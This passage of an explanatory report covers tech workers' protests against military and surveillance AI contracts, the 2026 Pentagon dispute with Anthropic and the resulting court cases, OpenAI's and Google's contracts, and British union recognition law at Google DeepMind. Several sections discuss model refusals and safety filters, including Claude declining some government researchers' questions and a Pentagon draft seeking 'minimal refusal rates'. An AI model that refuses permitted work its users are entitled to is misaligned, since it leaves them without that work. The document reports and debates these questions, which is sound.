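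| Amazon, facial recognition, 2018–2020 | Stop selling it to police | About 500 signatures, then internal emails | Not public | One-year halt to police use in 2020 | Amazon extended the halt indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft, headsets for the US Army, 2019 | Cancel the contract | More than 100 signatures | $479 million | Refused | The work continued, and Anduril took it over in 2025 |
| GitHub (owned by Microsoft), immigration enforcement, 2019 | Cancel the contract | Hundreds of employees and over 700 outside developers in open letters | About $200,000 | Refused but gave money to charities | No cancellation |
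| Google and Amazon, Project Nimbus, from 2021 | Withdraw | About 400 backers of the first letter, then sit-ins | $1.2 billion | Google dismissed about 50 people | Both companies kept the contract |
| Microsoft, Israeli military, 2024–2025 | End all work for it | A petition, interrupted speeches, a camp and a sit-in | $133 million over three years | Dismissed at least eight people, then cut some services to one unit | Microsoft kept its other work |

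The walkout was by far the largest of these protests. Boag and colleagues put it at more than 25% of Google's workforce, but Alphabet had about 94,000 employees at the time, so the true share was nearer a fifth. The protest concerned how Google treated its own staff, and the company could end forced arbitration, which had kept disputes out of court, without giving up a customer. The walkout is the clearest case in the table of a lasting result, partly because Congress later wrote some of the change into law.

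### Why did some campaigns work?

Belfield attributes the early successes to scarce skills and a shared culture. Belfield's paper applies existing theories of expert influence and workplace bargaining to activism from 2013 to 2019. Newcomers to AI could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year at the time, a sign that specialists were scarce. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Belfield warned that staff could lose influence if the supply of specialists caught up with demand.

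Scarcity alone does not explain the later defeats. AI researchers were in even greater demand in 2024 than in 2018, yet the letter from DeepMind's staff won no concessions. The Group of Nine were not especially hard to replace either. Boag and colleagues cite reporting that the air gap was not very difficult to build and that Google could have found other engineers to do it. Google probably worried less about replacing the group than about alienating people whom their colleagues respected.

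Ordinary software engineers lost bargaining power. Google announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023. For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 labour organisers from 28 American workplaces, who described colleagues afraid of being laid off next. Workers on employer-sponsored visas also risked having to leave the country if they lost their jobs. Reis suggests that AI workers' resistance to military contracts has weakened in recent years. The Nimbus and Microsoft campaigns suggest that companies' responses have changed too. Google held a debate in response to the Maven petition but dismissed workers over the Nimbus sit-ins.

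*No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) provides the best statistical evidence that scarce skills matter, though it covers a different kind of dispute. It analysed 71 incidents between 2008 and 2023 in which AI harmed workers, for example through software that managed them. Workers with recognised expertise or a strong position in the job market were more likely to get the harm fixed, while others had to turn to the law or regulators. An employer may be less willing to listen when workers with such expertise object on behalf of strangers.

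Press coverage helped in the Maven and Microsoft cases, but Nimbus also received plenty of coverage. Boag and colleagues argue that vocal minorities of 1% to 3% won some early campaigns, especially in 2017 and 2018, because companies feared losing recruits. Companies then learned that they could wait out an open letter and a few days of bad headlines. The Guardian's report on Unit 8200 was harder to wait out because it contained new facts that Microsoft had to check against its own rules. Less famous companies face little of this pressure. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) quotes earlier research that many ethical problems are "important but arcane", especially at companies that sell AI to governments or other businesses.

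Boag and colleagues borrow a rule from the union organiser Jane McAlevey, "High concession costs require high power", which fits Google's different decisions on Maven and Nimbus. The price of a single contract is evidently a poor measure of those costs, since GitHub refused to drop one worth only about $200,000, which its chief executive called financially immaterial. GitHub's owner, Microsoft, sold to many government agencies, and each of them might have wondered whether its own contract was safe if GitHub had given in.

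Executives' own views seem to matter more. In 2018 some people at Google were already uneasy about how Maven would look. The New York Times reported that Fei-Fei Li, then chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, had urged colleagues to avoid mentioning AI when they announced the contract. Nadella, by contrast, responded to the 2019 headset protest by saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies. In 2025 Microsoft acted only against a use that broke its existing rule against mass surveillance of civilians. Employees who ask a company to apply its own rule give executives a way to agree without changing policy.

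Agreement among staff is harder to measure, because petitions do not count the people who disagree. Maven drew no opposing campaign of similar size. Nimbus was more divisive, because it concerned a war on which colleagues strongly disagreed. *Weaving Privacy and Power* (Kapoor, Sun and colleagues, 2022), based on interviews with 29 organisers at American technology workplaces, reports that conflict with co-workers and retaliation by employers were among the most common risks they faced. A divided workforce also makes it easier for management to present a dismissal as protecting other employees.

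### From private doubts to a petition

Most ethical concerns never turn into a campaign. In a 2024 survey of 421 software developers, more than half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Most also said they would ignore the problem if their employer put them in a compromising position.

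In 2022, Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people, mostly experienced software engineers, about their concerns at work and what they did about them, and interviewed 21 of them. The most common concern was military use, which 17 respondents raised, followed by privacy (14) and advertising (13). People proposed technical fixes, argued that a change would also be good for business, asked for other assignments, worked slowly on purpose or resigned. Many could not risk doing more because they had too little saved or an insecure visa.

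Employees' success depended heavily on how much of the business they were questioning. When one engineer reported a fault in software that simulated construction cranes, the company investigated at once and found a data-entry error. Another engineer, who worked for a payday lender, objected to payday lending itself but saw no point in raising it, since the company could hardly agree without closing. A protest against a military contract falls somewhere between the two, because Google, unlike a weapons company, can survive without such contracts.

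Widder and colleagues criticise Belfield for treating AI workers as a single organised community. None of their interviewees who worked on AI felt part of one. The criticism is fair for the industry as a whole, but only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time, so the study provides little evidence about Google or DeepMind. The participants were also volunteers, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how common each concern is.

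An organiser who finds support still has to keep the group together. At one start-up in the study by Sum and colleagues, investors withdrew their funding after a union campaign became public, and managers told staff that a vote for the union would probably put the company out of business. At another workplace, management offered every employee a payment to leave. The remaining organisers and most of their colleagues accepted, and the union dissolved.

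### Did the protests cause the changes?

Researchers know about these campaigns mainly because journalists reported them. For *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2024), Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched news archives for protests in the technology industry and found more than 300 between 2010 and 2020. Only 25 involved AI, and ten of those opposed particular contracts. Seven American companies accounted for 58% of all the protests, partly because the search covered only English-language news.

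Boag and colleagues grouped the same archive's entries on ethics, up to 2021, into 150 separate actions. Letters and petitions made up 73 of these, and protest strikes only 11. They found no strike by a majority of a company's staff. The archive lists single actions rather than whole campaigns and often omits how many people took part, so nobody can calculate a reliable success rate from it.

Press coverage could inflate the apparent success rate of protests if journalists report wins more often than defeats. Suppose workers run 100 campaigns and win 10, and journalists report nine of the wins but only 30 of the 90 defeats. A researcher who relies on the press will find 39 campaigns and a success rate of 23%, more than twice the true rate. Concessions that managers make quietly would bias the estimate downward, but their number is unknown.

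A company may also have other reasons to do what protesters want. In December 2016, after Donald Trump had suggested registering Muslims, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to build databases that identified people by religion. Several large companies then made similar promises, and the government never pursued the plan. The companies gave up no business by making these promises, because nobody had commissioned a registry.

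Amazon halted police use of its facial recognition software two years after its employees' letter, but only weeks after the police killing of George Floyd drew millions of people into street protests. IBM had announced days earlier that it would stop selling such software, and Boag and colleagues' history of the campaign mentions no staff petition at IBM on the subject. Amazon might well have acted without pressure from its employees too. Their letter and years of research on the software's errors did at least give executives an existing demand to accept when they needed one.

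The evidence that protest caused the change is strongest for Project Maven. Google wanted the work and expected it to grow, and the Pentagon had not asked it to leave. Google decided not to renew the contract within three months of the first press reports, while employees were resigning and refusing tasks. It also issued its AI principles in response to a demand in the employees' petition. Bad publicity contributed to the decision, but much of it was about the employees.

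## Who decides how armed forces use the models?

When Google gave up Project Maven, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. But when Anthropic's own executives refused in 2026 to allow military use of the company's models without limits, the government tried to shut it out of all defence work. Employees at Google and OpenAI who wanted similar limits were therefore asking their managers to risk far more than one contract.

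### What a developer can control

A developer can write limits into a contract, such as a ban on using its model for domestic surveillance. If the customer breaks the ban, the developer may be able to sue or stop supplying the model, but it has to find out first.

A developer can also build limits into the product. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many also screen requests and answers with detectors like the one Sama's labellers helped build. Both safeguards respond to the text of a request, which often doesn't show its purpose. An analyst who asks a model to match a list of names with travel records could be tracking foreign spies or a group of protesters.

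Audits can catch some of what filters miss, but on a classified network, whoever reads the records needs a security clearance. A developer's power to end service depends partly on where the model runs. The developer can cut off access to its own servers, but a copy inside a sealed military data centre might keep working after the developer objects.

"Any lawful use" terms take away the developer's right to forbid anything the law permits. In the United States, the law permits a good deal of surveillance. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI system can assemble them into a profile of each person. Legal experts told Nolan that this is in practice mass surveillance and is currently lawful. The terms also make it harder for developers to justify filters that block lawful requests, because a refusal by the model obstructs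 the customer as much as a refusal by the company.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Anthropic was already supplying its Claude models for classified work, under terms that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

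In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept that language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Amodei refused on 26 February.

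Amodei's objections were narrow. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported foreign intelligence work and partly autonomous weapons, and wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. He argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, and that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. He also wrote that the Pentagon had threatened either to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company remove its safeguards. He pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied Claude was essential to it.

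On 27 February Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that contractors could still use Claude for anything unrelated to their Pentagon contracts.

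Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One, in Title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, concerns sabotage or manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

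In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the Title 10 designation in March and ruled against it on 27 August. She found that the designation broke the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The case under the 2018 act went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need to control its AI supply during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

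The majority relied on two incidents. Claude had declined some questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had objected that a potential operation would breach its terms. Pentagon officials feared that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the act does not require malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought it does. The majority also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public statements. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding.

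Anthropic has therefore won under one law and lost under the other, and the loss is enough to keep it out of Pentagon systems. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse found three major cases since 2018 in which the same court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

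### What OpenAI and Google signed

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth acted against Anthropic. OpenAI published part of the text the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that the deal had more safeguards than any earlier classified contract, including Anthropic's.

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows "all lawful purposes". It bars the military from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the ban could shrink if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. OpenAI says later changes would not matter because the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed. In the published excerpt, however, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a date that ties the contract to a particular version.

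OpenAI relies more on its technical controls. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps control of the safety filters and has staff with security clearances involved in the work. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not cover. This limit would rule out a drone that carries its own copy of the model, but it may not rule out a remote system that picks targets and sends them to a weapon.

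The agreement angered some OpenAI employees, and at least one senior employee resigned. Customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. On 2 March OpenAI announced a new clause under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The clause covers the use of data bought from brokers, which Amodei had warned about. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. Protest probably helped win these terms, but staff and customers complained at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

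News of Google's classified contract broke overnight between 27 and 28 April. The Information, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that the contract allows "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its filters when the government asks.

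| | Anthropic's former terms | OpenAI's agreement | Google's agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General permission** | National security work with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| **Domestic surveillance** | Binding ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Binding ban on intentional surveillance of Americans | Statement of intent |
| **Autonomous weapons** | Binding ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Binding only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Statement of intent |
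| **Safety filters** | Details not public | OpenAI says it keeps full control | Google must help to change them on request |
| **If the customer goes too far** | Details not public | OpenAI says it can end the contract after a breach | No veto over lawful decisions; rules on ending the contract not public |

LawAI's Charlie Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. He also read Google's terms as requiring the company to remove safeguards that block lawful uses. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. But Bullock warned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, and that unpublished clauses could undercut the ones it chose to release.

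A document that surfaced in September made that warning more pressing. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on contract papers, obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit, that described military models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the wording. A Pentagon lawyer confirmed that the document was genuine, then withdrew the confirmation, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. The draft shows what the Pentagon wanted, at least for a time, but not that OpenAI agreed to it. OpenAI has not released the full contract, so outsiders cannot check its denial.

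Google defended its contract as a responsible way to support national security. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company still believes AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Pentagon has said it has no interest in either. If both sides mean this, a binding clause would have ruled out little that they wanted to do at the time, and its absence matters mainly if a later official takes a different position.

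A developer can impose a binding ban on some military uses and still not know how armed forces use its models within those limits. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic did not know whether the US military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He added that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. Some employees who admired Anthropic's stand may have assumed its limits covered much more than they did.

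### Petitions and a brief for a competitor

Google employees had spent two months trying to prevent terms like these. On 26 February, Alex Turner posted a message in a Google DeepMind discussion channel urging the company to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart emoji. Turner noted their names and privately asked them to sign a petition, believing that Google discouraged people from organising directly through large internal channels.

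The petition gained about 250 signatures in a day or two. The signatories asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of its Gemini project, to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed their red lines. The New York Times reported on the petition soon afterwards. Many of the signatories opposed warrantless surveillance of people anywhere in the world, but they asked only for limits on surveillance of Americans because they thought Google was more likely to agree. Turner now regrets making that concession before negotiations had started.

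In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. The court's docket describes them as acting "in their personal capacities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They argued that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. Their employers stood to gain business from Anthropic's exclusion, which made the brief more credible than an ordinary statement of support. Dean signed it, and by Turner's account so did 18 people from Google DeepMind, including eight Turner had recruited. Microsoft filed its own brief for Anthropic. Google did not, although Turner had sent its lawyers several memos and warned them that the government could use the same threat against Google in any later negotiation.

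The last and largest petition was a letter from Google employees asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. More than 560 employees published it on 27 April, hours before the first report of the contract, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The number of signatories soon passed 600, and in early May an anonymous DeepMind researcher put it at about 1,000. Turner signed despite thinking that refusing all classified work was the wrong line to draw.

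The letter probably came too late to affect the terms. Its organisers also had trouble reaching their colleagues. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google never clearly told staff it was negotiating, so some employees had heard of neither the contract nor the letter. A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Many employees in 2026 learned of the contract only after Google had signed it, whereas the 2018 petitioners had months to gather support against a contract that colleagues could read about.

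### Turner's plan to win over a few senior people

After federal immigration agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January, Turner began looking for a way to stop Google from selling cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security. Turner widened the campaign to include the Pentagon when it started pressing AI developers for unrestricted terms.

Turner doubted that Google would care if 100 research engineers resigned. Turner reasoned that a few people drive most AI teams and are very hard to replace. Ten of them might have more influence than hundreds of ordinary staff, and Dean alone might have enough. Dean had publicly criticised immigration enforcement, and in 2018 he signed a pledge never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

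A small group also seemed harder to break up. Suppose ten senior researchers agree to leave together if Google signs. Google could offer several of them $15 million each to stay. Once a few accept, the rest no longer know who will keep the agreement, and each may conclude that leaving alone would achieve nothing. If the plan depends on one person, there is no coalition to split, but that person can end the plan by doing nothing.

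In February Turner wrote to Dean, who suggested an email to Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. None of the three replied. Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March, and Turner brought a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. Turner says several senior employees had signalled that they would support Dean if he confronted Pichai. Dean did not take up an offer to lead the review body. Turner has not described the rest of the conversation.

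On 1 April Turner wrote directly to Hassabis, who asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal. According to Turner, the two passed it to members of their teams, who liked it but said an answer would take months. Google signed before an answer came.

Turner also looked for help outside the company. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, said at a conference in Paris in February that his association would probably poll its members on a statement defending Anthropic. Turner says neither a poll nor a statement followed.

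Turner is the only source for the private messages and the lunch, and acknowledges that outsiders cannot check this account. The other people involved might describe these conversations differently. Other witnesses can confirm the petition, the brief and Russell's public remarks.

The campaign may have made the Pentagon warier of Google. On 18 March The New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped a military contract in 2018, and that Google employees' signatures on the brief had added to their concern. One former official told the paper that some in the administration feared Google might pull out again. Turner claims some credit for this wariness, having recruited Dean and nearly half of the Google signatories.

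The report relies on unnamed sources, but the mechanism it describes is plausible. Employees can make their company look like an unreliable supplier without changing executives' minds. This pressure was weak, however, because it lasted less than six weeks. It may even have encouraged the Pentagon to ask for stricter terms, since a buyer worried about a supplier's staff has good reason to deny the supplier a veto. The Pentagon also spread its risk by signing with Google and seven other companies. Under secretary Emil Michael then said it would "never again" depend on a single AI provider.

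Turner concludes from Google's terms that Dean never threatened to leave, because such a threat would have produced at least one binding limit. This is a guess, since Dean may have argued hard in private and lost, or may have thought he would do more good by staying. His public support for Anthropic went further than that of any other Google executive Turner knew of.

Google also had strong reasons to sign, regardless of what Dean did. It sells a great deal to the government and was fighting antitrust cases brought by the Justice Department. Anthropic's treatment had shown what might happen to a company that refused, and OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply the military. The nine cloud engineers who resisted secure military work at Google in 2018 could refuse to do a particular task, but Dean could only threaten to resign, and the Pentagon could have bought models elsewhere if he had.

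### A drone contest and a resignation

On 11 February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, after its entry was among those selected. Google told the government that it lacked the resources to continue, but records seen by Bloomberg mention an internal ethics review before the decision.

This suggests that Google's reviewers can stop a project, at least when they know what the customer intends to build. They have much less to examine in a contract for general-purpose models, because the military need not tell Google which lawful tasks it will use Gemini for. It may use the same model to draft supply orders and to analyse possible targets. Even a company that rejects every openly declared weapons project could therefore help to build weapons.

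Sofia Liguori objected to that uncertainty, among other things. She joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on AI to route electricity more efficiently. She began to doubt her role when she learned about Project Nimbus. Biddle reported that she stopped working the day after the Pentagon contract became known, using a mix of sick leave and holiday. She stayed at the company until October.

In a farewell letter, Liguori urged her colleagues to "stay human". She wrote that she could imagine AI cleaning up power grids and protecting ecosystems, but that developers were not building that kind of AI. She thought that racing to deploy AI agents now would do more harm than good. Turner would have accepted a contract with enforceable limits and wanted to allow uses such as missile defence. Probably no wording would have satisfied Liguori, who no longer believed in the product. Both kinds of objector can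 sign the same petition, but an executive who makes a concession may keep people like Turner and still lose people like Liguori.

Few others are known to have left over the Pentagon contract. By the summer, Turner knew of one other, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, who wrote that "management has lost its moral compass".

### Hassabis's case for working with governments

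Demis Hassabis signed the same 2018 pledge as Dean. After Google dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025, he told an interviewer that he had not compromised. In his view, the world has become more dangerous and nobody can assume that democratic values will prevail, so AI developers need to work with governments. He said that Google's principles had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

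Hassabis has also explained why he prefers influence to formal rules. Years earlier, he tried and failed to give DeepMind a more independent legal structure inside Google. He came to think that people draw bright lines in the wrong places when they set them years in advance, and that a governance board would probably fail in a crisis. By earning the trust of Google's leaders, he could be "at the table" when a safety question came up.

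Turner's best reply is to accept that democracies need military AI, but argue that a company could supply it for missile defence, logistics and many other purposes while refusing to let it choose human targets without human control. Hassabis's test of weighing a use's benefits against its harms also requires knowing what the use is, and Google has largely given up that information.

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and still obtained a binding clause on domestic surveillance, eight weeks before Google signed. This partly contradicts the argument Google could make that the Pentagon would accept only "any lawful use" and that refusing would have meant losing the contract to a less careful supplier. Google may have asked for the same clause and failed to get it, but nothing it has published indicates that it asked. As far as outsiders can tell, Hassabis's involvement did not win Google's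 staff any enforceable limits.

### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the country fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, and that the forces need full access to any model built into sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute, the think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or change a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

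This argument is serious because voters cannot remove Dario Amodei, and a commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will work. OpenAI partly agrees. In July it published principles for national security work that describe its role as helping to inform such decisions, "not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Employees who want a say over military contracts have even less of a public mandate than their chief executives.

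But a company can decline to sell something without taking command of the military. Amodei agreed that operational decisions belong to the military, accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and offered to keep Claude running during the switch. The government's argument justifies ending the contract, but it is a much weaker reason to bar other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, especially after the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the model once it was in use.

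In October, 17 former senior national security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and argued that the reasons came afterwards. They also warned that no developer can promise to keep its products safe if the Pentagon can punish companies for any safeguard it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If they are right, the ruling weakens the position of employees at every other developer, because an executive can now answer a petition by pointing to what happened to Anthropic.

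The appeal to elected authority also assumes that elected representatives have decided the question. Congress has never voted on whether the military may use AI to assemble profiles of Americans from purchased data. The practice is lawful largely because the rules were written before the technology existed. Congress could ban it or expressly allow it, and either vote would strengthen the Pentagon's argument. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. For now, the department that wants to use a model is also the first to judge whether the use is lawful, and few outsiders can challenge that judgement when the model runs on a classified network.

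## What could a union at an AI company bargain over?

None of the petitions at Google produced an enforceable limit on military use, and some staff at Google DeepMind in London decided they needed a union. British law can force an employer to negotiate with a union, but only over pay, hours and holidays. The DeepMind organisers mostly want other things, above all an end to military work.

### The campaign at Google DeepMind

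The campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite jointly represent the organisers. The same unions had sought recognition for Google's staff across Britain for more conventional reasons. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and worries about pay and disciplinary procedures. That effort reached the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that rules on union recognition (*CAC Outcome*, 2025). The effort had not won recognition by May 2026, when DeepMind told Fortune that no part of Google's British business had a recognised union.

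In spring 2026, 98% of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted backed seeking recognition. The union does not appear to have published how many voted. Google replied that there had been no vote to unionise, and indeed nobody had asked the rest of the staff. The 98% is therefore weak evidence of how many DeepMind employees want a union.

In early May John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, wrote to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, and gave the company ten working days to respond. The letter asked for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. DeepMind's leaders refused on 19 May but offered to meet through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (Muvija M, 2026) reported that this opened 20 working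 days of talks, which the two sides could extend.

The talks failed. Chadfield told WIRED that management had left them to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had acted in good faith from the outset and had listened to both opponents and supporters of the union. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee. The organisers emailed all British staff that day to say they wanted collective bargaining and "a say in how AI is developed and deployed".

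On 1 December Steinhorn said the ballot was still to come, and the committee does not appear to have announced whether it has accepted the application. Sources also differ on the size of the group. WIRED gave about 1,000 people in product-focused roles, and Steinhorn gave 1,200. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) says "over 1,000". These figures may describe different groups. If the committee accepts the application, Google will have five working days to supply its own count.

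### How a British union wins recognition

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made recognition easier to win. Since 6 April 2026 the process has worked as follows:

1. The union writes to the employer, which can agree, refuse or offer talks. DeepMind has passed this stage.
2. If they reach no agreement, the union applies to the committee. At least 10% of the proposed group must already be members. Before April the union also had to show that a majority would probably support it, usually with a petition.
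3. Once the committee accepts the application, the two sides have 20 working days to agree which employees the union would represent, known as the bargaining unit. If they can't, the committee decides, and it has to choose a group that is compatible with effective management.
4. If more than half the group are members, the committee normally grants recognition without a vote. Otherwise it arranges a secret ballot, and the employer and the unions split the bill.
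5. The union wins the ballot if it gets more than half of the votes cast. Before April, its supporters also had to make up at least 40% of the whole group, as the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains.
6. After a win, the two sides have 30 working days to agree how they will bargain. If they still can't agree after further help, the committee sets the procedure, and a court can order the employer to follow it.

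| | Group of 1,000 | Group of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Members needed to apply | 100 | 120 |
| Members normally needed for recognition without a ballot | 501 | 601 |
| Votes needed to win if half the group votes | 251 | 301 |
| Minimum votes needed under the old 40% rule | 400 | 480 |

Suppose the group has 1,200 people, of whom 250 are union members. That is enough to apply but too few to avoid a ballot. If 280 people vote for the union, 220 vote against and 700 don't vote, the union wins and bargains for all 1,200, although fewer than a quarter of them voted for it. Under the old rule, the union would have been 200 votes short. The DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn that they hope more than half the office will vote, which would make a win harder to dismiss.

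An employer cannot change the result by hiring more people after the committee receives the application. Those hires cannot vote and do not count towards the size of the group, according to *Trade Union Recognition*, a guide by Thompsons, a law firm that represents unions. The law also bars both sides from offering workers money for their votes or threatening them with dismissal.

The employer doesn't learn who has joined the union. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Validity Decision* (2026) describes a case in which the rail union RMT submitted the names of 21 members and the engineering company Telent submitted a list of 61 workers. An official compared the lists without showing either side the other's, and reported that 34.43% of the workers were members. RMT had applied on 8 May. The committee accepted the application a month later and confirmed on 30 July that it could proceed. At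 that pace, DeepMind's case would reach the same point in early February 2027, and staff would vote some weeks later.

### Why only pay, hours and holidays?

When Parliament created this procedure in 1999, the government's first draft listed many more subjects for bargaining, including discipline and the allocation of work. Ministers then cut the list to pay, hours and holidays. Under the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, as amended, bargaining imposed by the committee covers those three subjects unless the two sides agree on something else. Michael Wills, the minister responsible, called this "a minimalist selection" that both unions and employers would probably find restrictive. He expected them to avoid it by voluntarily negotiating a broader deal.

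Wills's reasoning works poorly at DeepMind because the short list of bargaining subjects suits Google. Steinhorn says management has told staff that they could bargain only over holiday pay and hours, not over contracts and technologies. That is broadly right about what the law can impose, but Google can still choose to discuss any subject.

The three subjects cover more than they might seem to. In *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017), the airline had been forced to recognise its pilots' union but refused to discuss most of a proposed system for drawing up rosters. Jet2 argued that the law covered only core terms, such as how many hours a pilot worked. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that rosters relate to hours because they determine when pilots work, and that a proposed joint committee to monitor rosters did too. But the court accepted that some proposals would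 be "too remote or indirect" to count.

A ban on weapons and surveillance work would almost certainly be too remote. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists the unions' other demands as an independent ethics oversight body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The ethics body would resemble the pilots' committee in form, but it would review customers and products, which have little to do with working hours. A right to refuse projects is closer to an ordinary employment term, but it would probably count as allocation of work, one of the subjects that ministers removed.

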